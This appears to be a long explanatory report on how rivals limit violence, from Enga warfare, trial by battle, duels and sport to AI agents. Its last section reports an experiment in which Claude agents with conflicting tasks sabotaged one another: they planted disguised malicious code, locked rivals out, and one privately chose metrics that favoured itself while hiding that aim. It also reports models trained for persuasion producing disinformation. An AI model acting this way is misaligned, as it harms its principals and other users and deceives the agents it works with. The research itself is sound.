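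The ranking probably overstates compliance with the ban on chemical weapons somewhat, because Morrow counted a state as complying if specialist histories did not report that it had used them. He included states that had none, on the assumption that they could have made some. His evidence that clear lines matter is also mixed. When at least one of the enemies had not ratified the treaty, clear violations provoked stronger responses than doubtful ones. When both had ratified it, clarity made no difference, but he had only ten doubtful cases of this kind, too few to settle the matter.

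### Honour and reputation

Fighters can gain honour through restraint even when nobody retaliates, provided that they can earn it without killing. The Dani said their leaders were important because they had killed many people. Heider found that the lists of killings were greatly inflated, since accurate lists would have meant the enemy had been wiped out long before. Men actually gained prestige through courage and skill, for example by standing at the front of a battle and never retreating, or by being clever in the bush. On the North American Plains, a warrior could win honour by touching an armed enemy and getting away.

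The same concern for reputation can prolong a war. An Enga clan that had suffered a theft or a killing needed to show that it could defend itself. The Dani believed that the ghost of a man killed by enemies would cause misfortune until his people killed someone in return, so each killing gave the victim's people a reason to kill again.

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home. This fits Morrow's finding that democracies behaved better when they had ratified a treaty and worse than other states when they had not. Part of the difference came from aerial bombing, which democracies used heavily and which no treaty in force covered. A general reluctance to harm people does not easily explain this pattern, since it should have restrained democracies with or without a treaty.

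### Enemies outside the convention

A limit may protect one enemy and not another in the same war. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War* reports that about 100,000 (4%) of the Western soldiers whom Germany captured in the Second World War died, compared with more than 3 million (57%) of the Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, and each held the other's men, whereas the Soviet Union had not ratified it. The treaty cannot explain the whole difference, because the German leadership had planned the war in the east as one of conquest and extermination, and regarded the people there as inferior.

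Retaliation also gives no protection to victims who cannot hit back, and civilians rarely can. United Nations forces bombed North Korea extensively, and it had almost no means of bombing them in return. Morrow looked for cases in which one side behaved well although the other constantly committed major violations. In most of them, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate. Only seven seemed to involve a deliberate choice to hold back, and all seven concerned the treatment of the wounded.

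Limits are harder to maintain as the stakes rise. In the Hawk–Dove game, restraint disappears once the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury, and a state facing conquest may be in that position. Morrow found more violations in intense wars and by losing sides, especially weak ones, though reciprocity and the type of rule had larger effects. A side close to victory also has a reason to break limits, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Morrow argued that when the first violation comes late in a war, the winner is more likely to commit it, and Chilton reports that the data supported him.

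### Guns among the Enga

The Enga of Papua New Guinea show how a limit on weapons can fail and how people can partly restore it. Australian rule brought a few decades of peace to the highlands, but *The End of War in Papua New Guinea* (2014) describes a sudden return of fighting in the mid to late 1970s. The Enga still fought with bows and arrows because they had chosen not to use guns in war, to avoid carnage. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recalled taking her lunch up a hill in the 1980s to watch a war.

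In 1990 some young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, against the wishes of most of their people. Their enemies had to get guns too, and clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos". Ambushes and raids replaced open battles. Wiessner and Pupu report in *Toward peace* that youths aged about 17 to 28 took control of the fighting. When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, armed young men told him his time was over.

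The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths per war from Wiessner and Pupu's records.

| Period | Average deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

About 500 wars killed 4,816 people in those twenty years. In a population of 400,000 to 500,000, that is roughly 50 to 60 deaths per 100,000 people a year, less than a fifth of Keeley's rate for the Mae Enga in the first half of the century. The two figures cover different areas and come from different methods, so the gap may not be real, but they show why the 3.7 deaths per war cannot prove that the old wars were mild. At Keeley's rate, a clan of 350 people would lose about one member a year, and a few small wars in a decade could easily cause that many deaths.

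The guns changed who could break the limit as well as how many people a war killed. Elders could stop an open battle of hundreds of men, but not an ambush by a few youths with rifles. The clans that had kept to bows then faced an enemy they could not match, and gave up the limit too. Similarly, French use of gas in the First World War began with a few minor violations by local units, then became centralised, heavier and clearly illegal from the Battle of Verdun in 1916.

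Recovery began when people were exhausted by war and had lost land, schools and trade. They turned to village courts, which the state had authorised in 1974 and where local leaders applied custom. The magistrates focused on compensation, usually in pigs, and gave little weight to punishment. Some 98% of the cases that reached them ended in compensation or an agreement to negotiate it. Only 10% of cases in the state's district courts led to a fine or jail, and the rest often failed because witnesses did not appear.

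The courts seem to have shortened wars before they prevented them. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009, but the share that killed one to five people grew from 23% in 1991–95 to 74% in 2006–10, while the share that killed more than fifty fell from 9% to 1%. Few wars broke out in 2010 and 2011. Exhaustion, the churches and the courts all changed at about the same time, so the figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to the courts alone. They do show that a society can reduce the killing without first getting rid of a deadlier weapon that has spread.

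Wiessner and Pupu did not expect the peace to be secure. Compensation works when relatives will pay for what one of them has done, and they may stop paying as clans grow and people barely know each other. Wiessner and Pupu also warned about discontented young men and conflicts over mining and other resources. In February 2024, an ambush and the gun battle that followed killed dozens of men in Enga.

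## Duels, champions and trial by combat: making the loser accept the result

A small contest can replace a war only if the loser does not then start the war. In about 546 BC, Sparta and Argos both wanted Thyrea, a border district that the Spartans had occupied. They agreed that 300 men from each side would fight for it and the winners would keep it. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), the rest of both armies went home first so that neither could help its men if they were losing.

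By nightfall only three of the 600 were alive, two Argives and a Spartan named Othryades. The Argives ran home to report a victory. Othryades took the weapons and armour of the Argive dead to his camp and stayed at his post. When the armies came back the next day, the Argives argued that they had won because more of their men had survived. The Spartans answered that the Argives had fled while their own man had held his ground. The argument turned into the full battle that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Sparta won, but many men on both sides died in addition to the nearly 600 already killed.

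Herodotus wrote about a century later, and some of the detail may be legend, but the quarrel was real and lasting. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* reports that in 420 BC Argive ambassadors asked for the right to fight for the land again. Either city could issue a formal challenge if neither was suffering from plague or war, and the winners could not chase the losers past the frontier. The Spartans first thought this foolish but gave way. The terms Thucydides lists still did not define victory.

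At Thyrea, one side counted survivors and the other looked at who held the field, and the two cities had not agreed which would decide the winner. The loser might have rejected even a clear result. With only three of 600 men left alive, the fight was too close to give either city much reason to think it would lose a battle between whole armies, and no outside power would punish the side that broke the agreement.

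### What the loser could get by fighting on

In the earlier territory example, B thought A's chance of winning a war was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, which made war worth 0.32 to B after accounting for the damage. Suppose A and B send champions instead and agree that the winner takes everything. A's champion would win 90% of the time if A is strong and 30% of the time if A is weak.

If A's champion wins, B should raise its estimate that A is strong from 50% to 75%. War is now worth 0.24 to B. That is less than before but more than the zero B gets by conceding, so B fights.

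B would concede if the agreement left it a share larger than 0.24, or if the penalty for breaking the agreement were larger than 0.24. A more informative contest makes both conditions easier to meet. If the champions' fight proved that A was strong, war would be worth only 0.16 to B.

### Hired champions in English courts

Medieval courts had the clear rule and the penalty that the agreement at Thyrea lacked. *Trial by Battle in France and England* (Elema, 2012) describes trial by battle as a form of legal proof in which a single combat before a judge decided a difficult lawsuit. According to *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011), it was England's main way of deciding who owned land from the Norman Conquest of 1066 until 1179.

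Each party offered to prove its right through a champion. In theory the claimant's champion had to be a witness to the claim, but the courts ignored the fact that many were hired fighters. The champions fought with short clubs and small shields. Either could win by killing his opponent or making him cry "craven". The champion of the party who held the land could also win by staying on his feet until the stars came out, so a draw left the land with its holder. The same rule at Thyrea would have favoured Sparta, which already occupied the district.

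After the fight, the king ordered the sheriff to put the winner in possession of the land, and the judges announced the winner's title in public. A loser who tried to take the land by force would then have had to defy the king as well as a neighbour. The beaten champion, if he survived, paid a fine of £3 and could never again be a witness in someone else's case.

Because the court enforced the verdict, the contest did not have to resemble the fight it replaced. A champion's skill with a club did not indicate how many armed men his employer could raise.

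Most cases that mentioned trial by battle never reached a fight. The historian M. J. Russell found 598 such cases in England between 1200 and 1250. The parties formally pledged to fight in 226 of them, and champions fought in 123, or about 21%. Leeson infers that nearly 80% were settled, though he notes that some battles may have been called off because a party died or failed to appear, and that some records may be missing. The count also mixes land disputes with criminal cases. Russell found only one land dispute in which a champion died.

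Settlements usually left the weaker side with something. In one case, Juliana de Shobnall and Godfrey de Shobnall came to terms after their champions had entered the arena. Juliana got an acre at once and 20 shillings. Godfrey kept the rest of the land for life, and after his death it would go to Juliana and her heirs.

In another case, a prior claimed land from a knight named Edward. After many blows both champions sat down, and neither dared attack again. Edward kept the land but agreed to do homage to the prior and pay him 19 shillings a year. The prior could have demanded more if he had known that Edward's champion had lost his sight in the fight. A contest can thus bring the sides close enough to settle even when they have not learned everything from it.

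### Did battle put land in the right hands?

Leeson goes further and argues that trial by battle was efficient. A landholder usually needed the consent of his lord and heirs to sell, so land that a court gave to the less productive user would probably stay with him. Judges who could not identify the true owner therefore had a reason to favour whoever valued the land more. Hiring a champion needed nobody's consent, and good champions were expensive, so the side that valued the land more had reason to spend more on them. One abbot promised Henry of Fernberg £20, while the less impressive John of Smerill would get £8 if he won. The Abbot of Meaux hired seven champions for one dispute to leave his opponent with the second-rate ones.

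Leeson models this as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose the claimant values the land at £60 and the holder values it at £40. If the claimant spends d and the holder spends t, the claimant expects to gain 60d/(d + t) − d and the holder expects to gain 40t/(d + t) − t. Each side keeps spending until an extra pound raises its expected winnings by only a pound. The claimant then spends £14.40 and the holder £9.60, so the claimant wins 60% of the time.

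An ordinary auction would always give the land to the claimant, who values it at 60, for a little over the other party's valuation of 40. But whoever received the money, perhaps a judge or the losing party, would profit from encouraging false claims, so Leeson counts the whole payment as a social loss. On the same basis, battle loses the 24 spent on champions, plus 8 for the 40% chance that the land goes to the party who values it less, for a total of 32. In general, battle loses less than an auction if the lower valuation is more than half the higher one.

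The economist Gordon Tullock had used trial by battle to mock modern litigation, and Todd Zywicki agreed with him that such trials were pure waste. Leeson's model counters this view only if most of the money spent in an auction is lost. A payment transfers wealth, and does harm only to the extent that it encourages people to bring false claims or become champions. In the example, battle is better only if more than half the money spent under either system is wasted in this way.

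Wealth is another difficulty, because a rich man could outspend a poorer one who valued the land more. Leeson replies that courts seem to have barred battles between people of very different status, and that a lord might help pay for a productive tenant's champion. He has no data on what most parties spent, and the prices he quotes come from the thirteenth century, after the period he is explaining. The many settlements fit his theory, but they also fit any account in which both parties wanted to avoid a risky fight.

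Leeson's explanation for the decline of trial by battle has a similar weakness. In 1179 Henry II's government let landholders choose a jury of twelve knights instead of a battle, and most did. Leeson points out that land became much easier to sell between 1175 and 1200, so it mattered less who received it first. But landholders may simply have preferred a jury that could know the facts. His efficiency argument is plausible but unproven. The evidence that courts could make a losing party give up land is much stronger.

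### The duel of honour

Men who fought duels of honour had no court to enforce the result. The duellists, mostly aristocrats, fought privately and illegally from about 1500 to 1900, often over trivial insults. Each brought a second, a companion who helped to arrange the terms. Allen and Reed (2006), in *The Duel of Honor*, argue that the duel was a screening device that let a ruling class pick out members it could trust. Governments filled many posts through patronage, and nobody could easily see whether a man had built ties that gave him much to lose by betrayal. A duel could reveal this, because only a man with much to lose would risk his life to keep his standing.

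Suppose standing is worth a tenth as much as his life to a man with deep ties, and a fiftieth as much to an adventurer who plans to cheat and leave. A duel with a 5% risk of death separates them, because the first man will fight and the second will not. If the risk is 1%, both will fight, and if it is 15%, neither will. This could be one reason duels followed strict codes. It also means skill should count for little, since an expert shot could otherwise pass the test without caring much about his standing.

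The screen works only if the group excludes those who fail it. Allen and Reed quote Samuel Johnson's remark that men had agreed to banish from their society anyone who accepted an insult without fighting.

The duel also avoided much of the problem of getting a loser to concede, because both men could satisfy honour by exchanging shots and neither had to hand over a prize. For the same reason, a duel of this kind could not have settled who owned Thyrea.

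Historians know of 172 duels from the reign of George III (1760–1820), with 69 recorded deaths, or about one death for every five men who fought. The true rate was probably lower, because duels were illegal and those that hurt nobody were easier to hide. Allen and Reed report that duels became less deadly over time.

If they are right, duelling should have faded as governments found other ways to choose and supervise officials. Britain fits this only loosely. It opened most civil service posts to competition in 1870, when duelling there had nearly stopped, although earlier reforms had already reduced patronage.

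The economists Christopher Kingston and Robert Wright offer a rival explanation based on credit. In their account, a man who refused a duel could no longer borrow, because anyone who lent to him would lose access to credit too. Duelling would then decline as banks replaced personal lending. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Dueling* objects that this logic could support any norm, including wearing clothes in public. The objection is a good one, because the threat of exclusion can explain why duelling lasted but not why it began.

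A third possibility is that the authorities began to use exclusion against duellists. In 1844 the British army changed its rules so that officers could lose their commissions for duelling. An officer could then more easily defend a refusal to fight as obedience to the rules, while one who fought to protect his career could lose it. Patronage, personal lending and official tolerance all declined in the same century, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered most.

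### How the format changes who wins

Single combat also tends to favour the stronger contestant more than a crowded fight does. Fea, Boisseau and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels in the evolution of extreme weapons*, using the computer players built into the war game StarCraft 2. These players follow programmed rules to gather resources, build armies and fight until only one is left. The researchers gave one player either a higher skill setting or units that could absorb 20% more damage, then had it fight one to six opponents with no alliances.

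The stronger player won far more than half of its duels, but its advantage shrank as the researchers added opponents. With more than four contestants, it won less than an equal share. Fea and colleagues suggest it may have taken more territory than it could manage, or worn itself out by attacking too much. Weakened players seemed to do better against more opponents, but that trend was too uncertain to rely on.

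The researchers ran another 540 battles without the gathering and building. One player began with advanced units and each opponent with a larger force of basic ones. The advanced units again gave a greater advantage in duels, so the effect does not depend only on what happens before the fighting. However, the players could not form alliances, and weaker rivals that joined forces might reduce the advantage further.

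Numbers matter in a similar way when groups fight. CSIRO's *Ant warfare* describes a model by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester in which a few strong soldiers do best if a battle is a series of duels. An army's power is then its soldiers' strength multiplied by their number. If every soldier can attack at once, its power is strength multiplied by the square of the number, because a larger army both deals more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more soldiers.

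Suppose 10 soldiers, each three times as strong as an enemy, face 20 weak ones.

| Format | Ten strong soldiers | Twenty weak soldiers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series of duels | 3 × 10 = 30 | 1 × 20 = 20 | The strong |
| Everyone fights at once | 3 × 10² = 300 | 1 × 20² = 400 | The weak |

*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* reports results in line with this from experiments with simulated armies and real ants. Small armies of large ants did better against large armies of small ants in complex surroundings, where it is harder for many fighters to surround one.

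Rivals therefore have good reason to argue about the format before they fight, as would AI agents choosing between a tournament and an open fight. In the original territory example, where A's chance of winning a war was known, both sides would agree to a winner-takes-all contest only if A's chance of winning it were between 48% and 68%. If A has the better champion and would win a duel 80% of the time, B should refuse. If B has more fighters and A would win a mass fight only 30% of the time, A should refuse. They might still agree to a duel if a handicap on A's champion brought A's chance into that range.

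## Sport, gift-giving and song contests: competing for prestige

When champions fight to settle a dispute over land, the losing side still goes without the land. Rivals may accept defeat more easily if they compete for rank or reputation instead. This works only if people who would have fought over land, goods or revenge treat reputation as the prize. Spectators decide who has earned it, and rules keep the contest less harmful than the fight it replaces.

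Getting rivals to accept the new prize is the hardest part. In the earlier territory example, B could expect 0.32 of the land's value from war. If a match leaves the land with A, B will be satisfied only if it expects to gain honour worth more than that. Insults and feuds are easier to settle this way, because people who want revenge are often already trying to restore their reputation.

Prestige can also add to the original prize, which makes fighting more attractive. In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, 40% of the population are Hawks and 16% of contests become fights. If every winner also gains prestige worth 3, the share of Hawks rises to 70% and the share of fights to 49%. Although winners gain more, the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 1.05.

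If spectators instead honour only those who win without escalating, prestige worth 3 reduces the share of Hawks to about 14%, and Hawks disappear if it is worth more than 4.

### Counting coup

On the North American Plains, warriors counted coup (French for "blow") by claiming public credit for brave deeds. Access Genealogy's *Counting Coup* lists the usual deeds as killing an enemy, scalping one, and being the first to strike one, alive or dead. Striking first was the bravest because the warrior had to get so close. A Cheyenne warrior might rush in alone and strike an enemy with a whip before trying to shoot.

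The honours were easy to see and remember. A warrior who came back unhurt received an eagle feather, according to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *Counting Coup on the Plains and Overseas* (2016). A wounded warrior's feather had a red mark and was a lesser honour. Men also recounted their deeds at feasts. According to Access Genealogy, the Blackfoot ranked touching an enemy or capturing his gun above killing him, while the Teton Dakota also thought highly of taking a scalp.

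The Blackfoot ranking gave warriors a reason to hold back, but prestige did not replace the other prizes of war. Raiders wanted horses as wealth, and they earned honour both by stealing them and by killing. *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare* (Glowacki and Wrangham, 2013) reports that small-scale societies offering warriors more kinds of benefit had higher death rates from conflict. This is consistent with added prestige encouraging fighting, but such societies may also reward warriors more because their wars are deadlier.

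Plains warfare was also changing for other reasons. In *Blackfoot Lodge Tales* (1892), Grinnell thought the Blackfoot had little reason to go to war until they acquired horses, though he admitted that nobody knew how they had lived before. Other Plains peoples fought deadly wars long before horses arrived. At Crow Creek in South Dakota, attackers killed nearly 500 villagers in the fourteenth century.

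Raids between the Plains nations ended in the late nineteenth century, after hunters had destroyed the bison herds and the United States had confined the nations to reservations. The end of the raids therefore can't be attributed to the custom of counting coup.

### Song duels

Inuit song duels came closer to replacing a fight. Two people with a grievance stood before their camp and took turns mocking each other in song, and the audience's laughter showed who was doing better. In an often-retold case from East Greenland, a man divorced his wife, then wanted her back after she had married someone else. He and her new husband sang insults at each other in front of about thirty people, then exchanged presents and embraced.

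A good singer could win with a weak case, just as a rich litigant could win by hiring a good champion. The winner's prestige lasted because the audience remembered the songs. *Arms and the poet (cont'd)* quotes Penelope Eckert and Russell Newmark, who write that people remembered the best duelling songs, and sometimes entire duels, and sang them again for entertainment. The explorer Knud Rasmussen learned many of these songs from people who had heard them from their elders.

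Inuit also sang such duels with friends for fun, so an insult in a song could pass as a joke. This probably helped both singers drop a quarrel without admitting they had been wrong.

Song duels did not prevent all serious violence. In the 1920s, Rasmussen visited a camp of fifteen Copper Inuit families in northern Canada and found that every grown man had taken some part in a killing. The collectors were mainly interested in the songs, so it is hard to know how many quarrels ended with a duel and how many later turned violent.

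Police, traders and missionaries were also changing life in the Arctic at this time. Police began to arrest people for killings, while missionaries discouraged the drum songs. If killings became rarer in these years, song duels probably weren't the cause, because the duels were becoming rarer too.

### Wars of property

At a potlatch, a ceremony of the Pacific Northwest, a host gives property to guests, who accept it as witnesses to his claim to a name or rank. Among the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia (called the Kwakiutl in older books), rival chiefs used potlatches to outdo each other. A chief might give away thousands of blankets or break a copper, a valuable shield-shaped plate, and his rival lost standing if he couldn't match it.

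In *Fighting with Property*, the anthropologist Helen Codere (1950) argued that these contests had replaced war. She took her title from the Kwakiutl, who spoke of "wars of property" instead of "wars with blood". According to ABC BookWorld's summary, she thought the change took place within twenty years of European contact.

One clear advantage of the potlatch as a substitute for war was that guests who lost in rank still received goods such as blankets, because the host gained honour by giving them away. But no rule limited how much a chief could give. If each gift had to be half as large again as the last, a contest that began with 1,000 blankets would reach about 11,400 by the seventh gift. The potlatch spared lives, but it could ruin a chief, and nobody received any goods when he broke a copper to shame a rival.

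Edward Hummel notes in his review that Codere supplemented anthropologists' work with early travellers' accounts and government reports, which helped her date the changes. Her evidence that war declined as potlatches grew is therefore stronger than her evidence that potlatches replaced war.

Several other things changed at the same time. The Hudson's Bay Company opened a trading post at Fort Rupert in 1849, and trade and wages brought in far more blankets to give away. In 1865 a British warship shelled the village beside the post. Epidemics reduced the Kwakwaka'wakw population by more than three-quarters between the 1830s and the 1920s. Ranks had mostly been inherited, but so many heirs died that more people could compete for the vacant positions.

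The old wars had also been fought for material gain as well as rank. The Kwakwaka'wakw often raided the Bella Coola, their neighbours to the north, for stored food, and other peoples on the coast raided for slaves to sell. A potlatch could not supply either, so trade, wages and British gunboats probably did much to end the raids.

The government then banned the potlatch, from 1885 to 1951. People continued to hold potlatches in secret, and in 1921 the authorities charged about 45 people after one large gathering. Warfare did not return during the ban. If the potlatch had been the main thing preventing war, we might expect some raids to have resumed.

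### How violent games became sport

The sociologists Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning tried to explain how rough English pastimes became regulated sports. Medieval football could involve whole villages, with no fixed number of players or finishing time. In its review of their book *Quest for Excitement*, the Virginia Quarterly Review describes games of the period in which players could legitimately use lethal means to win.

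Players at Rugby School wrote down their football rules in 1845, and the new Football Association followed in 1863. Written rules allowed strangers from different schools to play each other. To write them, players also had to decide which injuries were acceptable. The founders of the Football Association argued over hacking, or kicking an opponent's shins, and one club left rather than give it up.

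Referees came later, because the early rule-makers expected gentlemen to settle disagreements themselves. As matches became more competitive, each side brought its own umpire, and in 1891 a neutral referee took charge. Equal numbers gave both teams a reasonable chance, as weight classes did for boxers. Sport en Commun's summary of the book lists equality of opportunity among the features that separate modern sport from earlier, warlike contests.

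Elias connected these changes to the growth of the state. *The Genesis of Sport as a Sociological Problem* (2022) summarizes his theory that the amount of violence a society permits depends on how its state develops and how its members learn to restrain themselves. As people became less willing to commit or watch violence, sport gave them some of the excitement of battle with much less danger.

Rule-makers have to maintain the balance that this excitement depends on. By the 1920s, English defenders had become so good at catching attackers offside that matches were growing dull. A change to the offside rule in 1925 made attacking easier, and goals in the Football League rose from about 2.5 to 3.4 per match the next season.

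On Elias's account, people were already becoming more peaceful when regulated sport appeared, so we cannot assume that sport caused the change. The wars and genocides of the twentieth century are an objection to his wider theory. Dunning (2011), in *‘Testing’ Elias*, replied by separating violence into ten categories, and concluded that the critics had not refuted the theory. But a theory that covers war, crime, punishment and sport over many centuries is difficult to test, and Dunning was defending work he had helped to write.

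### Does sport drain off aggression?

*Beliefs in symbolic catharsis* (Wann, Carlson and colleagues, 1999) reports that earlier research consistently refuted the idea that playing or watching a rough sport uses up aggression that would otherwise come out in violence. Psychologists call this supposed process catharsis, and the paper says that much of the public still believed in it.

Heelas (1983), in *Anthropological Perspectives on Violence*, found the evidence more mixed. In a typical experiment, someone annoys the participants, who then get two chances to hurt that person, one later than the other. In some studies, participants were less aggressive the second time. In others, they were more aggressive even though their bodies had calmed down, especially when the experimenters had removed the usual reasons for restraint. Feeling calmer after a match is therefore weak evidence that a person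 will behave more peacefully.

In 1973, the anthropologist Richard Sipes tested whether combative sports are a substitute for war by comparing ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. If they were, they should have been more common among the peaceful societies. Sipes found them in nine of the warlike societies and only two of the peaceful ones, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. He concluded that cultures tend to be consistent, so those that value aggression in war value it in sport too.

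Twenty societies is a small sample, and a defender of catharsis could reply that the warlike ones would have fought even more without their sports. Later work makes Sipes's explanation more plausible. Ember and Ember (2004), in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, report that societies that fight more wars train boys to be more aggressive. Societies that an outside power had forced to stop fighting put less emphasis on this training, which suggests that war encourages the training and not only the reverse.

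Team games may have been part of that preparation. PsyPost's *Study of hunter-gatherers suggests team-based play fighting builds up the skills used* (2018) describes research that found records of team contact games in 46 of 100 hunter-gatherer cultures. Players had to keep track of several teammates and opponents at once, as members of a raiding party would. The resemblance does not prove that people played the games to prepare for raids.

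*Societal Restrictiveness and the Presence of Outlets for the Release of Aggression* gives some support to the opposite view. It found that societies that restrict open hostility between members tend to provide more approved outlets for aggression. But it counted warfare as one of those outlets, alongside games of physical skill, so the result does not show that games reduce war.

The political scientist Andrew Bertoli compared countries that narrowly qualified for the World Cup with countries that narrowly missed it. In qualifying rounds between 1958 and 2010, 142 countries finished within two points of the cutoff. The two groups were similar in politics, wealth and past aggression, so Bertoli treated narrow qualification as close to random. He then counted how often each country threatened, displayed or used military force against another.

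The countries that narrowly qualified became much more aggressive during the World Cup year than those that narrowly missed out. Their actions were also more severe. On a scale from 1 for a threat to 20 for starting a war, the median over the next two years was 15 for the qualifiers and 11 for the others. The effect was larger in countries where football was the most popular sport. Bertoli found a similar increase in a second sample of 78 countries that either narrowly qualified for regional championships or narrowly missed them.

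Countries that played each other at the World Cup also had more disputes with each other afterwards. According to Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017), disputes between opponents rose from nine to 21, and the number of pairs with at least one dispute rose from nine to 14. These numbers are small, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison between countries that narrowly qualified and those that narrowly missed out.

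Losing a match may cause resentment as well. Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018) reports that a group-stage match between two countries made their trade with each other 12% more likely to fall. In *Politics on the Podium*, Bertoli says the losers seem to import less from the countries that beat them.

Football can also make people more peaceful towards their compatriots. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019) compared survey answers that people in 25 African countries gave just before and just after their national team's matches. After a victory, people were 37% less likely to identify mainly with their ethnic group, and they trusted other groups more. Defeats had no clear effect. Countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations then had 9% fewer episodes of civil conflict than those that narrowly missed out.

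Depetris-Chauvin and his colleagues see no contradiction between their findings and Bertoli's, because a stronger national identity can unite a country while turning it against foreigners. A similar mechanism may operate within a city. Hate crimes in Liverpool fell after the Egyptian footballer Mohamed Salah joined the local club, according to research that Bertoli describes. Fans seem to become friendlier to people they see as part of their own side, which does little to ease disputes with rivals.

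None of these studies tests whether a match can settle a particular dispute. World Cup opponents do not agree to give up a border claim if they lose, so they compete for prestige on top of their existing disagreements. Bertoli's results are good evidence against the idea that sport automatically makes rivals more peaceful, but they do not rule out that a contest could settle a dispute if both sides accepted it in place of a fight.

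### Rank as a prize for AI agents

Prestige works as a prize only if the contestants value it and an audience remembers who won. Inuit singers cared what their neighbours thought and had to go on living with them. An AI agent may have no lasting interest in its reputation, and the agents it meets may not remember it.

AI agents respond to rank under some experimental conditions. Rachum and colleagues' agents formed hierarchies, and Barkett's language models deferred more often when they had the junior title. But neither experiment offered an agent higher rank in return for giving up something it wanted.

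Models can learn to compete for an audience's approval if training rewards them for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. In the election task, the models gained 4.9% in vote share while producing 22.3% more disinformation. An audience that awards prestige must therefore be able to check what it is rewarding.

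The audience could be a shared record of results that remains when an individual agent's memory is lost. Developers could make agents value rank by giving the highest-ranked ones more work or computing power, but rank would then be a material prize, and agents would have the same reasons to fight over it as over any other resource. Training agents to value rank for its own sake would avoid this, but might make them seek it when nobody had asked them to compete.

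Prestige is also of little use to a principal who needs the disputed resource. If two agents compete for a server and one gives it up in return for a higher rank, its user still has no server. The agent has in effect taken a bribe, unless its principal agreed to the exchange or benefits from the rank. A company might benefit, since a high position on a public leaderboard can attract customers, but an individual user probably would not.

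Ranking agents can create rivalry where there was none, because one agent can rise only if another falls. If agents can improve their chances by spending more, as in Leeson's model of trial by battle, two equal rivals together spend half the value of first place, and ten together spend 90% of it. If agents already in a dispute over servers are also ranked, they may waste computing power competing for both rank and servers.

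Awards for meeting a fixed standard would create less rivalry. Any number of Plains warriors could earn an eagle feather. A shared record could likewise credit every agent that keeps to the agreed limits or concedes after losing. If nearly every agent earned this credit, it would be less of a distinction, but it could still help others decide which agents to trust.

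## What AI agents do when their goals collide

Some AI agents have fought over something that only one of them could control, and a few ended the fight with a contest they designed themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible tasks. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth machine held a program written in Python, which one agent had to rewrite in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The agents had four hours in each episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

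The researchers based the design on a behavior that Anthropic had seen in real use. But they created this conflict on purpose, and the agents had enough control over the shared machine to shut one another out. The results therefore show what agents do once they are in conflict, but not how often ordinary work leads to conflict.

### From sabotage to settlement

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another, although nobody had told them to fight. They stopped rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and planted malicious code, sometimes disguised as another agent's work.

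The agents' ignorance of one another's instructions contributed to their conflict, much as private information about strength contributes to wars between states. An agent whose work keeps being undone cannot easily tell whether the other agent is an attacker or a colleague with a different task.

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Ending | What it means |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out |
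| Passivity | All but one of the agents refuse to take part |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict is still going on when the run ends |

Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs (about 118 of 120). Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-review software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force, but does not explain where these figures come from. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

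Many truces began when an agent realised that its rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents wrote apologies in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. The 98% figure is based on how runs ended, so it includes these runs as well as those in which no agent was locked out. An agent that restores access after winning shows restraint, but it negotiates from a position of strength, and a real company might have lost work during the lockout.

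Anthropic concluded that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can be quicker to use force. This fits the earlier point that fighters have an incentive to strike first when their weapons can end a fight immediately.

### A tournament to choose the language

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents proposed and held a tournament. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the codebase.

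In its private reasoning, the Rust agent expected Rust to win a comparison on any objective measure, and it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favor Rust, and it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and gave up the codebase.

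The other two agents had good reason to object to this format. Suppose that fighting on has a 40% chance of leaving nobody with a working program, and that otherwise each of the three agents is equally likely to win. Each agent then has a 20% chance of completing its task. If the Rust agent would win the tournament 70% of the time and the other two 15% each, the Go and TypeScript agents should refuse and keep fighting.

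They may have accepted because they misjudged their chances, but they may also have cared about more than their own tasks, such as avoiding further damage or leaving the users with a good program. If they accepted only because they didn't notice that the measure favored Rust, a more careful agent might refuse the same offer. If they cared about the damage, the arrangement could still work when everyone knows who is likely to win.

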